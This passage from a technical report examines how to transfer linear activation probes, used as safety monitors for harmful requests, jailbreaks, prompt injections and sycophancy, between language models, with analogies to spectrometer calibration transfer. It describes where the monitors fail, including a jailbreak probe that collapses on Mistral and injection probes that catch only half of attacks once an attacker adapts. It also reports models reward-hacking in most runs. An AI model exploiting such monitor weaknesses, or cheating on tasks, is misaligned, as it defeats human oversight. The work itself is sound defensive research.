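Separately trained models differ in width, depth and coordinates. The six models in Alpman and Altun's study have 32 to 48 layers and 2,560 to 4,096 numbers per activation. Two of them, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, have the same width but 36 and 42 layers, so it isn't obvious which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. The usual solution is to match layers by relative depth. Alpman and Altun read activations about 60% of the way through each model, which means layer 22 of 36 or layer 29 of 48. At 50%, the AUC of their moved probes for true statements was 0.67, compared with 0.82 at about 60%.

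Equal width and depth aren't enough for a probe to work on a different model. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which match in both, the average AUC was 0.497, about chance. Bakker and Louizos repeated that test with probes for answers to trivia questions and got an average of 0.480, with single results from 0.196 to 0.695. Reversing the sign of a probe with an AUC of 0.196 would give a fairly good AUC of 0.804, but you need labels to know that the sign should be reversed.

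### Rotating the probe

Alpman and Altun use Procrustes analysis, the chemists' method that allows only a rotation. They run 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset, through both models and record the activations at the last token. Let A hold the old model's activations and B the new model's, with one row per sentence, after subtracting each model's average. The method looks for the rotation R that minimizes

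‖B − ARᵀ‖²

The solution starts from the matrix BᵀA, which records how strongly each new coordinate varies together with each old one. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

BᵀA = UΣVᵀ

Procrustes analysis discards the stretch Σ and keeps the two rotations, so R = UVᵀ. The probe's new weights are Rw.

The 90-degree rotation from the earlier toy example shows how this works. Suppose four sentences have the old activations (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and the new activations (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). Then BᵀA has the rows (0, −2) and (8, 0). The 8 is larger than the 2 only because the sentences vary more along the first old axis. Removing this stretch leaves the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which form the matrix for the 90-degree rotation. This matrix turns the old weights (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required.

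If the models have different widths, R is rectangular but the formula stays the same. With 600 sentences, R can use at most 599 dimensions of the activations, and the rest have no effect on its output.

The probes were the simplest kind, with weights equal to the difference between the two classes' average activations. Alpman and Altun first tested 12 transfers among four Qwen and Gemma models, then added Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B for 18 more transfers.

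| Task | AUC of new probe | AUC of moved probe | Above-chance AUC kept, first 12 transfers | Above-chance AUC kept, next 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe vs. alarming prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard vs. easy math problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True vs. false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

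The AUCs are medians for the first 12 transfers. A high percentage doesn't always mean a good monitor, since the moved probe for hard math problems kept 95% of a weak signal. The percentages also depend on which new probe the moved probe is compared with. On TruthfulQA, a new logistic probe does better than a new difference-of-means probe, and the moved probe kept only 74% of the logistic probe's above-chance AUC.

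On XSTest, the gap between moved and new probes is larger in recall than in AUC. At a 5% false-positive rate, the moved probes caught a median of 81% of the unsafe prompts across all 30 transfers, compared with 86% for new probes.

A lab that replaces its model repeatedly might have to move a probe more than once. Two rotations in a row, fitted on different sentences, typically kept 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUC of a single direct rotation, though the worst chain kept 47%. A lab that has several older models can also move a probe from each and average the weights. On the three tasks where there was a real gap between a moved probe and a new one, averaging closed 38% to 46% of it.

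A text classifier is a natural alternative because it needs no transfer. Alpman and Altun trained two small ones, and both did slightly better than the moved probes at detecting prompt injections similar to their training examples, with an AUC of 0.996. On a different set of injections, their AUCs were 0.59 and 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the moved probes.

### Measuring angles to shared prompts

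Bakker and Louizos don't estimate a map between the models. They describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles. This is a relative representation. The angle between an activation u and an anchor's activation v is

angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change these angles. In the toy example, the harmful and harmless prompts are 143 degrees apart before and after the rotation. To use an old probe on a new model, the lab runs the anchors through the new model once and then computes the angles for each incoming prompt.

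Bakker and Louizos avoid having to match layers by joining the activations of all layers into one vector before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Using angles loses little information. On the model where they were trained, probes on angles had an AUC of 0.949 for unsafe replies to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, compared with 0.965 for ordinary probes.

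They tested the method on two small pools of models and three kinds of task. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's reply unsafe. The trivia probes predicted either the right answer to a multiple-choice question or the model's own answer. The math probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether it would be correct.

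| Task | AUC of new probe | AUC of moved probe, average source | AUC of moved probe, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct math solutions (MATH-500) | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| Right answer (MMLU, two choices) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Right answer (TruthfulQA, two choices) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |

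Bakker and Louizos report that probes moved to another model keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUC on average in each setting. That figure uses the last column, for which they trained probes on several models and chose the one that transferred best. A lab with only one old model can't make that choice and should expect results closer to the middle column. The share kept is then about 76% instead of 85% for the two safety datasets together.

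Even with a selected source, recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell further, from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat.

The method may also help when a lab updates a model without replacing it. When Bakker and Louizos repeated Duan's test, they included probes that used angles computed from all six monitored layers together. These probes kept more of their accuracy than ordinary probes after both quantization and refusal training. They also did better than probes that used angles from one layer at a time, so combining layers probably explains part of the advantage.

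### Aligning only what the probes read

Lee and Kondor argue that a map between two models only has to reproduce the part of the activation that affects the probes' scores.

Suppose a lab has two probes for activations with three numbers, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Neither probe uses the third number, so each gives the activations (3, 1, 7) and (3, 1, −2) the same score, which makes the two activations equivalent for this pair of probes. Mathematicians call the space formed by merging equivalent points a quotient, and Lee and Kondor call their method quotient alignment.

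Lee and Kondor stack the weights of k probes into a matrix W with k rows. A singular value decomposition of W keeps only the directions that affect at least one score, which leaves at most k coordinates per activation. A ridge regression on unlabeled texts then links these coordinates to the new model's activations. If two probes are nearly identical, one of the remaining directions is the tiny difference between them, and small regression errors have a large effect on it. They therefore recommend a varied set of probes over a large one.

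Eleven probes were moved from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. The table shows the AUC for the five main ones. The last column shows the results for a control, a network with random weights.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
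| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

All five probes transferred well within the Qwen family. On Mistral, four of them kept at least 80% of their above-chance AUC, but the jailbreaking probe kept only 36%. The harmful-content probe looks stable, but some of its score probably comes from the wording of the text, since it reached an AUC of 0.632 even on an untrained network.

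Lee and Kondor also used the moved probes to influence what a model says. They had each model write eight replies to a prompt and used the probes' scores to choose one. For harmful prompts, the share of chosen replies that helped with the request fell from 40% to 20% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 74% to 58% on Mistral. The method also led to refusals of 5% to 6% of harmless prompts.

For the probes in W, quotient alignment is no more accurate than a map of the full activation. Lee and Kondor say its advantage is that it shows which other probes the map covers. They left a probe for privacy violations out of W and found that only 1.4% of its direction lay in the space the other probes use. The probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.68 after quotient alignment, compared with 0.93 using a map of the full activation.

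Lee and Kondor call cases like this "silent failures" of the full map, because only labels could have shown that the transfer was trustworthy. But the full map worked here, and quotient alignment discarded a good probe. A lab that already has the privacy probe can add it to W. The coverage check is more useful as a warning about probes that someone wants to add after fitting the map.

### Which method works best?

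Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes rotations with relative representations on the same 30 transfers and 600 SQuAD sentences. The AUC in the table summarizes the four main tasks, and recall is for XSTest at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Method | Type of probe | AUC | Above-chance AUC kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Difference of means | 0.878 | 94% | 81% |
| Procrustes | Logistic | 0.820 | 76% | 51% |
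| Relative, all layers | Difference of means | 0.706 | 51% | 41% |
| Relative, all layers | Logistic | 0.712 | 52% | 6% |

This is far below the 85% that Bakker and Louizos report for relative representations. The anchors are a more likely cause than a faulty reimplementation, because the same probes did well on the models they were trained on. Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the probe's own training prompts, while Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences. Angles to sentences about history or geography may carry little information about whether a request is harmful. Bakker and Louizos also found that accuracy dropped when the anchors and the test prompts came from different datasets. With BeaverTails anchors and probes, the average AUC for Toxic-chat on a different model was only 0.643.

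Differences in scale between layers also contribute. When one layer's activations are much longer than another's, they dominate the angle, and which layers dominate varies from model to model. Scaling every layer's activations to the same length raised the AUC of the logistic probes from 0.712 to 0.735.

The comparison shows that Procrustes is much better than the relative method when a lab has only neutral text, but not which is better with anchors from the monitor's own task. Procrustes also takes less compute and storage. It needs one layer and 7 KB of weights per probe, while the relative method reads every layer and stores about 148 MB of anchor activations. The relative method's extra 7 milliseconds per prompt would rarely matter, but collecting activations from every layer might be inconvenient.

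Quotient alignment relies on ridge regression. Alpman and Altun tested a similar method, which uses ridge regression to predict the old probe's scores from the new model's activations. With SQuAD sentences, it reached an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.878 for Procrustes rotation. With unlabeled prompts from the monitor's own tasks, the two methods scored almost the same (0.903 and 0.902). The rotation's advantage therefore seems to depend on using text unrelated to the task.

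This may partly explain why Dingeto found the opposite ranking. Dingeto fitted the maps on the same kind of stories that the probes had to classify, and had enough pairs of activations to fit a flexible map.

### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

When Alpman and Altun fitted more flexible maps on SQuAD sentences, the maps predicted activations for new SQuAD sentences better than a rotation did, yet the moved probes were less accurate. Increasing the number of sentences from 600 to 20,000 didn't change this:

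| Map, fitted on 20,000 sentences | Variance explained on new sentences | AUC of moved probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one scaling factor | 41% | 0.891 |
| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 66% | 0.875 |
| Ridge regression | 66% | 0.870 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 58% | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 64% | 0.849 |

The differences in AUC are small but consistent. With 600 sentences, the rotation was ahead of every alternative on all four tasks.

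Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps shrinking some directions much more than others. About 97% of the variation in activations for SQuAD sentences lies in the quarter of directions where they vary most, so predicting the other directions accurately does almost nothing to reduce a map's total error. When a map can't predict a direction well, it minimizes error by predicting values near the average. Ridge regression kept 88% of the activations' size in the top quarter of directions but only 12% in the bottom quarter.

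Some probes need those neglected directions. About 20% of the TruthfulQA probes' squared weight and 40% of the MATH-500 probes' squared weight lies outside the top quarter. If a probe gives equal weight to one direction from the top quarter and one from the bottom, w = (1, 1), ridge regression changes its weights to (0.88, 0.12), so it barely uses the second direction. A rotation doesn't shrink either weight.

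Moving a probe by rotation doesn't reproduce the weights of a newly trained probe. The cosine between moved and new weights was 0.43 on average. For MATH-500 it was around 0.13 in the main experiments, but the moved probes kept about 95% of the above-chance AUC. Two probes with very different weights can still rank prompts similarly, because weights on directions where activations hardly vary have little effect on the scores.

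### Why simpler probes transfer better

Difference-of-means probes transferred better than logistic regression probes on three of the four main tasks and equally well on the fourth. Over the first 12 transfers, their AUC on XSTest was 0.970, compared with 0.911 for logistic regression. On MATH-500, it was 0.776 compared with 0.705.

The two kinds of probe treat quiet directions (those with little variation) differently. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, the difference-of-means weights are

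w = μ₁ − μ₀

Logistic regression behaves more like linear discriminant analysis, an older classifier whose weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a class. Multiplying by its inverse raises the weights on quiet directions. This helps on the old model, because a small but steady difference between classes is good evidence. But Alpman and Altun found that quiet directions match less well across models than those with a lot of variation.

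Suppose the classes differ by 3 units along one direction, which has a standard deviation of 3, and by 0.3 units along a second, independent direction, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference-of-means weights are (3, 0.3), and the discriminant weights are (0.33, 30). If the scores are normally distributed, the difference-of-means probe has an AUC of 0.76 on the old model and the discriminant probe has an AUC of 0.99. If the classes no longer differ along the second direction in the new model, but its standard deviation is unchanged, the difference-of-means probe stays at 0.76 and the discriminant probe falls to 0.59.

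To test this explanation, Alpman and Altun blended the two formulas, using

Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ + γσ²I

in place of Σ, where σ² is the average variance of the coordinates. With γ near 0 this is discriminant analysis, and with γ = 1 it gives the difference of means. As γ rose from 0.001 to 1, the AUC of the moved probes rose on all four tasks, most of all on TruthfulQA, from 0.602 to 0.824.

The probe that is best on the old model may be a poor choice for transfer. On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUC on the old model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it slightly on the new one. More training data can widen the gap between the two models. With γ = 0.1, going from 30 to 300 TruthfulQA training examples raised the AUC on the old model from 0.83 to 0.89 and lowered it on the new one from 0.72 to 0.62.

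When Bakker and Louizos shortened the instructions around their trivia questions, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.111 AUC on the model they were trained on, while probes moved between models changed by only about 0.011. They tentatively suggest that the best probes on a single model rely partly on features that stop working when the model or the wording changes.

There is at least one exception. When probes were trained on one set of prompt injections and tested on another, logistic probes moved to a different model had an AUC of 0.835, and difference-of-means probes had an AUC of 0.781.

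### Where transfer fails

Transfer is less reliable when the label depends on what the model does. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, a form of sycophancy. When the probes were moved to a different model, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes, partly because different models change their answers on different prompts.

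Moved probes do poorly on long documents, but the change of model explains little of this. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, they had an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.76. Probes trained on short prompts reached only 0.77 on long documents without a change of model, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84.

Some transfer failures are specific to particular models. In Bakker and Louizos's two-choice TruthfulQA test, probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B had an average AUC of 0.464, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The model answered only 56% of the questions correctly. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, probes almost always transferred better to models that answered more questions correctly.

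This pattern is encouraging for upgrades, which usually replace a weaker model with a stronger one. In a separate test on MMLU, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion had an AUC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a new probe. A probe moved in the opposite direction had an AUC of 0.505.

But probes can transfer poorly even to a capable model. Probes for correct math solutions had an AUC of about 0.52 when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where a new probe reached 0.785. Trivia probes moved to the same model worked well. Bakker and Louizos think the poor math result might be partly due to the model's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, but they had no similar model to compare it with.

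The failure of Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking probe on Mistral is the most worrying for safety, because detecting jailbreaks is a typical use of a monitor. The probe's AUC dropped from 0.974 to 0.669. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from about 66% to 4%. The toxicity probe, moved between the same two models by the same method, still had an AUC of 0.926.

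## How many transfer samples are needed, and which ones?

Chemists have used from 7 to about 60 transfer samples to move calibrations between spectrometers. To move probes between language models, Bakker and Louizos used as few as 300 prompts, while Alpman and Altun tried up to 20,000. A correction with more unknowns needs more samples, but in tests on probes, choosing prompts for their relevance helped more than adding thousands of neutral ones.

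### Picking samples that cover the range

Every transfer sample costs a chemist time, so it makes sense to pick a few that differ as much as possible. A common tool for this is the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which compares the samples' spectra:

1. Choose the two samples that are farthest apart.
2. For each remaining sample, find the distance to the nearest chosen one.
3. Choose the sample for which this distance is largest.
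4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough samples.

Suppose a chemist wants to choose four of six samples, and each spectrum has only two readings, so the samples are points in a plane: A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (5, 1), D (8, 0), E (4, 5) and F (7, 1). The algorithm starts with A and D because they are the farthest apart.

| Sample | Distance to the nearer of A and D | Distance to the nearest of A, D and E |
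|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| E | 6.4 | already chosen |
| F | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The algorithm adds E and then C. It leaves out B and F, which are almost copies of A and D.

The main alternative is to choose the samples with the highest leverage:

leverage = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the vector of the sample's readings, m is the average of all samples, and S is the sum of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over all samples. Leverage measures how far a sample lies from the average, relative to how widely the samples spread in that direction. When there are more wavelengths than samples, S has no inverse, so chemists calculate leverage from a few PLS sums instead.

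In the example, E has a leverage of 0.79, A and D have 0.39 each, B has 0.25, F has 0.16 and C has 0.02. If the chemist picks the top four, E, D, A and B, the set includes a near-copy of A and nothing from the middle. One way to avoid this is to subtract, after each choice, whatever the remaining samples share with the chosen one, then recalculate their leverages.

Both methods favor extreme samples, even when they are bad measurements. If E were a faulty reading, leverage would pick it first and Kennard-Stone third. Morais, Paraskevaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Standardization of complex biologically derived spectrochemical datasets*, therefore remove outliers before choosing samples.

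Neither method uses the property that the calibration predicts. Two samples with very different spectra can have the same protein content, for instance if one is more coarsely ground than the other. A variant called Rank Kennard-Stone is also designed to cover the range of the property, and Mishra and colleagues report that it gives precise transfers with fewer samples.

### Sample numbers in chemistry

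In *Transfer of a calibration model for the prediction of lignin in pulpwood*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved a calibration from one portable spectrometer (the parent) to three others. They used the Kennard-Stone algorithm to choose 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 wood samples. The table shows each method's lowest error, in percentage points of lignin, and the number of samples that produced it. The parent's error was 0.84.

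| Child instrument | Uncorrected | Direct standardization | Piecewise direct standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the parent | 2.77 | 1.32 (30 samples) | 1.34 (10 samples) |
| Different model, same maker as the parent | 9.21 | 0.93 (30 samples) | 0.97 (10 samples) |
| Different maker | 5.86 | 1.97 (30 samples) | 4.77 (5 samples) |

The error of direct standardization generally fell with more samples, and might have fallen further with more than 30, the largest number tested. On two instruments, the piecewise method did almost as well with 10 samples, as expected of a method with fewer unknowns. On the third, the piecewise method's error rose as Zhang and colleagues added samples, and they conclude that the method doesn't suit that instrument.

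Slope and bias correction has only two unknowns, so a handful of samples should be enough. In this study, however, it increased the error on all three instruments, to 15.5 points in the worst case. That result is hard to believe, because the uncorrected predictions on that instrument had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, so a well-fitted straight line should leave an error of about 1 point. The formulas as printed seem to fit a line that turns the parent's predictions into the child's, then apply it to the child's predictions, which would push them further from the true values.

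Calibrations that cover more varied material may need more transfer samples. *Transferability of a large mid-infrared soil spectral library* found that 50 worked best for a large library of soil spectra. The most accurate method in that study was spectral space transformation, which converts a few sums across wavelengths instead of every wavelength.

Counting spectra can overstate how many distinct samples a transfer set contains. Morais and colleagues used direct standardization to transfer a classifier, which detects ovarian cancer from infrared spectra of blood plasma, to two other instruments. Of the numbers of transfer spectra they tried, 55 gave the fewest errors on a validation set and raised accuracy on the two instruments from 67% to 78%. But all the spectra came from ten plasma samples with ten spectra each, so the 55 varied much less than spectra from 55 separate samples would.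 Similarly, in *Calibration transfer for bioprocess Raman monitoring using Kennard Stone Piecewise Direct Standardization*, a single batch of cell culture was enough to correct for a new device, but monitoring one batch produces many spectra. A lab that makes 600 prompts by filling in one template would also have fewer than 600 useful transfer samples.

### Range and stability

Transfer samples should cover the range of later measurements. Suppose a chemist fits a slope and bias correction to four wheat samples, and each reading has a random error of 0.2 points of protein. If the samples contain 9%, 11%, 13% and 15% protein, the corrected value for wheat with 15% protein has a typical error of 0.17 points. If they instead contain 11.4%, 11.8%, 12.2% and 12.6%, the typical error is 0.68 points.

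The samples also have to stay the same between the two measurements. Morais and colleagues warn that if a sample degrades, the correction will include that change as if it were a difference between the instruments. A sealed piece of plastic or ceramic lasts for years and can be used to detect a shift in the wavelength scale. But it contains no water, starch or protein, so it can't be used to measure how differently the two instruments respond to them. Real wheat can be used for that, but it changes as it ages.

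For language models, neutral sentences are like the generic standard, and prompts from the monitor's own traffic are like the real product. A lab may prefer neutral sentences for privacy, since it may have to delete its users' prompts or may not be allowed to share them. Stability is not a reason to prefer them, because prompts, unlike physical samples, don't degrade.

### How many prompts does a probe need?

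Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for their trivia and math probes and 600 for their safety probes. Alpman and Altun normally used 600 SQuAD sentences but also tested more. The table shows the AUC of moved difference-of-means probes on the four main tasks and on prompt injections from a dataset the probes weren't trained on.

| Sentences | Rotation, main tasks | Rotation, new injections | Ridge regression, new injections |
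|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.882 | 0.778 | 0.674 |
| 2,000 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.788 |
| 5,000 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.803 |
| 20,000 | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.823 |

Using 33 times as many sentences raised the AUC by only 0.009 on the main tasks. The extra sentences helped noticeably on the new injections, although that test had only 116 prompts. Ridge regression gained more than the rotation did, which fits the chemists' experience that flexible corrections need more samples.

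### Relevant prompts help more than extra ones

Alpman and Altun also varied the kind of text. One set mixed prose, computer code, conversations and text in ten languages other than English. Another used unlabeled prompts like those the probes have to classify, with no overlap with the test prompts. These results are for rotations:

| Text used to fit the rotation | Main tasks | New injections, difference of means | New injections, logistic |
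|---|---|---|---|
| 600 SQuAD sentences | 0.878 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| 5,000 SQuAD sentences | 0.888 | 0.849 | 0.913 |
| 600 mixed prompts | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| Up to 600 prompts from the probe's own task | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.956 |

The mixed set made almost no difference on the main tasks, but for injections 600 mixed prompts did better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences. The gain came from the conversations and the other languages, while code alone hardly helped. Using only conversations lowered the AUC for true statements by 0.028, so a mixture seems safer than any single type of text.

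Prompts from the probe's own task did best overall. Much of the gain on the main tasks came from the probe for true statements, whose score rose from 0.806 to 0.857. The prompts for that probe used the same template as the test, and Alpman and Altun say this contributed to the gain. For injections, the advantage over the mixed set was too small to be certain.

A random sample of real traffic may work less well than these task prompts, some of which came from OR-Bench, where alarming prompts are common. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 600 has a 94% chance of containing none. The lab could add some prompts from its logs that scored high on the old probe, which needs no labels. Like Rank Kennard-Stone, this would cover the range of the property as well as the range of inputs.

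Prompts from another domain can work for fitting a rotation but not for setting the threshold. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from an injection dataset. With that threshold, the moved probes raised false alarms on 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. New probes raised them on 27%, so moving the probes wasn't the main cause.

### Directions the prompts don't cover

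A rotation fitted on 600 prompts uses at most 599 of several thousand dimensions and sets the rest to zero, because once the lab subtracts the average, two prompts lie on a line through the origin, three lie in a plane, and so on.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the third is the same for every prompt used to fit the map. After transfer, a probe with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) keeps only its weight of 0.6 on the first number. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only in the third number, the transferred probe gives both the same score. This could happen to a monitor for personal information if none of the prompts used to fit the map contained a phone number or an address.

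If a probe's direction in a 4,096-dimensional space were random, 599 dimensions would capture only about 15% of its squared length. Real probes lose much less, because text tends to vary along some of the directions they use. Alpman and Altun estimate that using 600 sentences for the transfer lowers the highest possible cosine between moved and new weights by 10.5% for harmful requests, 15.9% for XSTest, 18.3% for true statements and 30.4% for hard math problems.

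There is little evidence so far that this limit causes most transfer failures. Alpman and Altun had expected logistic probes to transfer worse when more of their weight lay outside the main directions of the 600 sentences, but they found almost no correlation (0.01) on the four main tasks. Going from 600 to 20,000 sentences raised the average cosine between moved and new weights from 0.28 to 0.43 but barely changed the AUC. Those tasks are fairly broad, so the result may not hold for narrow ones.

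After fine-tuning, though not after a switch to a different model, the lab can fit the probe's new weights with a penalty for moving away from the old ones. The probe then keeps its old weights in every direction the prompts don't cover. Those weights may be slightly out of date, but keeping them is probably better than setting them to zero.

### What to keep before retiring the old model

Pharma Manufacturing's *NIR Calibration Transfer* advises scanning the transfer samples on both instruments side by side, under exactly the same conditions. A lab can't do this once the old model is gone, so it has to save the old model's side of the comparison in advance. This list is an inference from how the methods work, not an established procedure:

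- the exact text of the prompts, including some harmful ones, and any recorded replies that the probe reads
- the old model's activations on them, preferably at every layer
- the old probe's weights, offset and threshold
- the chat template and its settings, including any date it inserts
- the layer and token position, and whether the probe averages over tokens
- the numerical precision of the model and of the stored activations.

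The same text can produce different activations under different settings. Alpman and Altun fixed the date in the templates of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, switched off the models' thinking mode, and read the activations at the last token after the marker that opens the model's reply. They ran the models in one 16-bit number format and stored the activations in another.

At 4,096 numbers per prompt and 16 bits per number, the archive of activations for 20,000 prompts takes up only about 160 MB per layer, or 5 GB for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping that model's weights would take about 16 GB but would be safer, because the lab could later run prompts it hadn't thought to include. Keeping the weights may be impractical for much larger models, since the lab would also need hardware and software that can still run them.

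Alpman and Altun's work shows why it helps to keep results for each prompt. When they repeated their sycophancy experiment, three AUCs came out 0.012 to 0.014 lower, and the number of prompts on which a model changed its answer shifted by at most two in each set of 300. They hadn't saved the original label for each prompt, so they couldn't compare the two runs prompt by prompt.

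## When is it better to retrain the probe, and what do labs do?

A lab that still has its labeled prompts should usually train a new probe. It can run the prompts through the new model, record the activations and refit the probe's weights. Alpman and Altun, whose paper is about transfer, call retraining "inexpensive and usually preferable" here. Transfer makes sense mainly when the labels are gone or can't be shared, or when someone has to maintain many monitors on many versions of a model.

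### What transfer saves

Transfer saves little computing for a single probe. Duan's monitors had at most 1,000 labeled examples each, so retraining one takes at most 1,000 runs of the new model. Fitting a rotation on 600 sentences takes 600 runs of the new model, plus 600 of the old one if the lab didn't save its activations.

What transfer does save is labels. To estimate how many, Alpman and Altun trained probes directly on the new model with only a few labeled examples, and looked for the number of labels at which the best of these matched the moved probe:

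| Task | Labels matched by a probe from one old model | Labels matched by an average over several old models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe vs. alarming prompts (XSTest) | 4 or fewer | 6 |
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 19 | more than 64 |
| True vs. false answers (TruthfulQA) | 21 | 27 |
| Hard vs. easy math problems (MATH-500) | 57 | more than 64 |

If an expert needs five minutes to write and label a prompt, 57 prompts take less than five hours. Even a lab that has lost all its labels could therefore often start again within a day, as long as the labels describe the prompt and not the model's behaviour. Testing the new probe would take more labels, but a moved probe needs testing too.

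Alpman and Altun tried starting from the moved probe and adjusting it with a handful of labels. This met the standard they had set in advance on only one of the four tasks (TruthfulQA, with 16 labels).

*Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI's interpretability team, describes another way to get by with few labels: combining a probe with a prompt that contains a direct question about the property. The team reports that this works better than either the question or the probe alone and needs little training data. But the monitor then has to process an extra prompt each time, which uses up some of the compute saved by using a probe.

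Retraining also seems to produce a probe that is harder to evade. Alpman and Altun's prompt-injection probe, after being moved to a new model, caught only 50% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate once an attacker adapted to it. At the same false-positive rate, combining moved probes from four layers caught 64%, while training on the new model caught 83%.

### Four labels or five hundred?

Lee and Kondor's quotient alignment looks much more valuable, because probes moved this way often match new probes trained on 500 labels. But a new probe trained on far fewer labels can be almost as accurate.

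A simple model shows why. Suppose the two classes are D standard deviations apart, and activations vary equally in d independent directions. A difference-of-means probe trained on few examples has errors in both averages, which tilt its weights away from the best direction. To reach a share f of the best possible separation, it needs about

labels = 4d f² / (D² (1 − f²))

with half of them in each class. The table uses d = 20 and compares an easy property (D = 3) with a hard one (D = 1.1).

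| Share of separation reached | AUC, easy property | Labels, easy property | AUC, hard property | Labels, hard property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.972 | 38 | 0.758 | 282 |
| 95% | 0.978 | 82 | 0.770 | 612 |
| 99% | 0.982 | 438 | 0.779 | 3,256 |

For the easy property, a moved probe with an AUC of 0.972 is worth 38 labels, and one with an AUC of 0.982 is worth 438. The hard property needs about seven times as many labels for the same share. This may be why, in Alpman and Altun's test, the moved probe for math problems was worth the most labels even though it had the lowest AUC of the four.

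The experiments also differed in ways that favored Lee and Kondor. They could fit their maps on text related to the probes' tasks, while Alpman and Altun used 600 neutral sentences. Most of Lee and Kondor's transfers were between Qwen models, while Alpman and Altun's main figures average over models from four families. The probes also detected different properties, and a new probe may need more examples to learn toxicity than to separate the prompts in XSTest.

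Neither estimate gives a lab with 1,000 labeled prompts a reason to prefer transfer. A typical figure is also a poor guide to how any one probe will perform, as the failure of Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking probe on Mistral shows.

### Why chemists would rather not start again

The chemist's equivalent of retraining a probe is measuring every calibration sample again on the new spectrometer. Grain ages, so many old samples are no longer usable, and each replacement needs a laboratory analysis. At two hours per protein test, one person would need about 29 years of full-time work to test replacements for the 30,000 samples in the USDA's wheat calibration. By comparison, scanning 30 transfer samples on two instruments takes two hours, at two minutes a scan.

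Calibration transfer therefore saves chemists an enormous cost, while a lab that can simply rerun its labeled prompts saves almost nothing.

### When the old labels no longer apply

Labels that describe the model's behaviour are an exception, because a new model behaves differently. Alpman and Altun compared which prompts made each of their models change an answer to please the user. Agreement between the models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lab that trained a new probe on the old labels would teach it to predict the old model's behaviour.

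Moving the old probe doesn't solve this problem either. On one subset of the prompts, disagreement between the models' labels accounted for 98% of the accuracy the difference-of-means probe lost in transfer. The lab has to generate replies with the new model and label them.

That can get expensive when the behaviour only shows up in long transcripts. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models cheated in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Agent transcripts like these can run to millions of tokens, and Goodfire considers it too slow and expensive to have a second language model judge them all.

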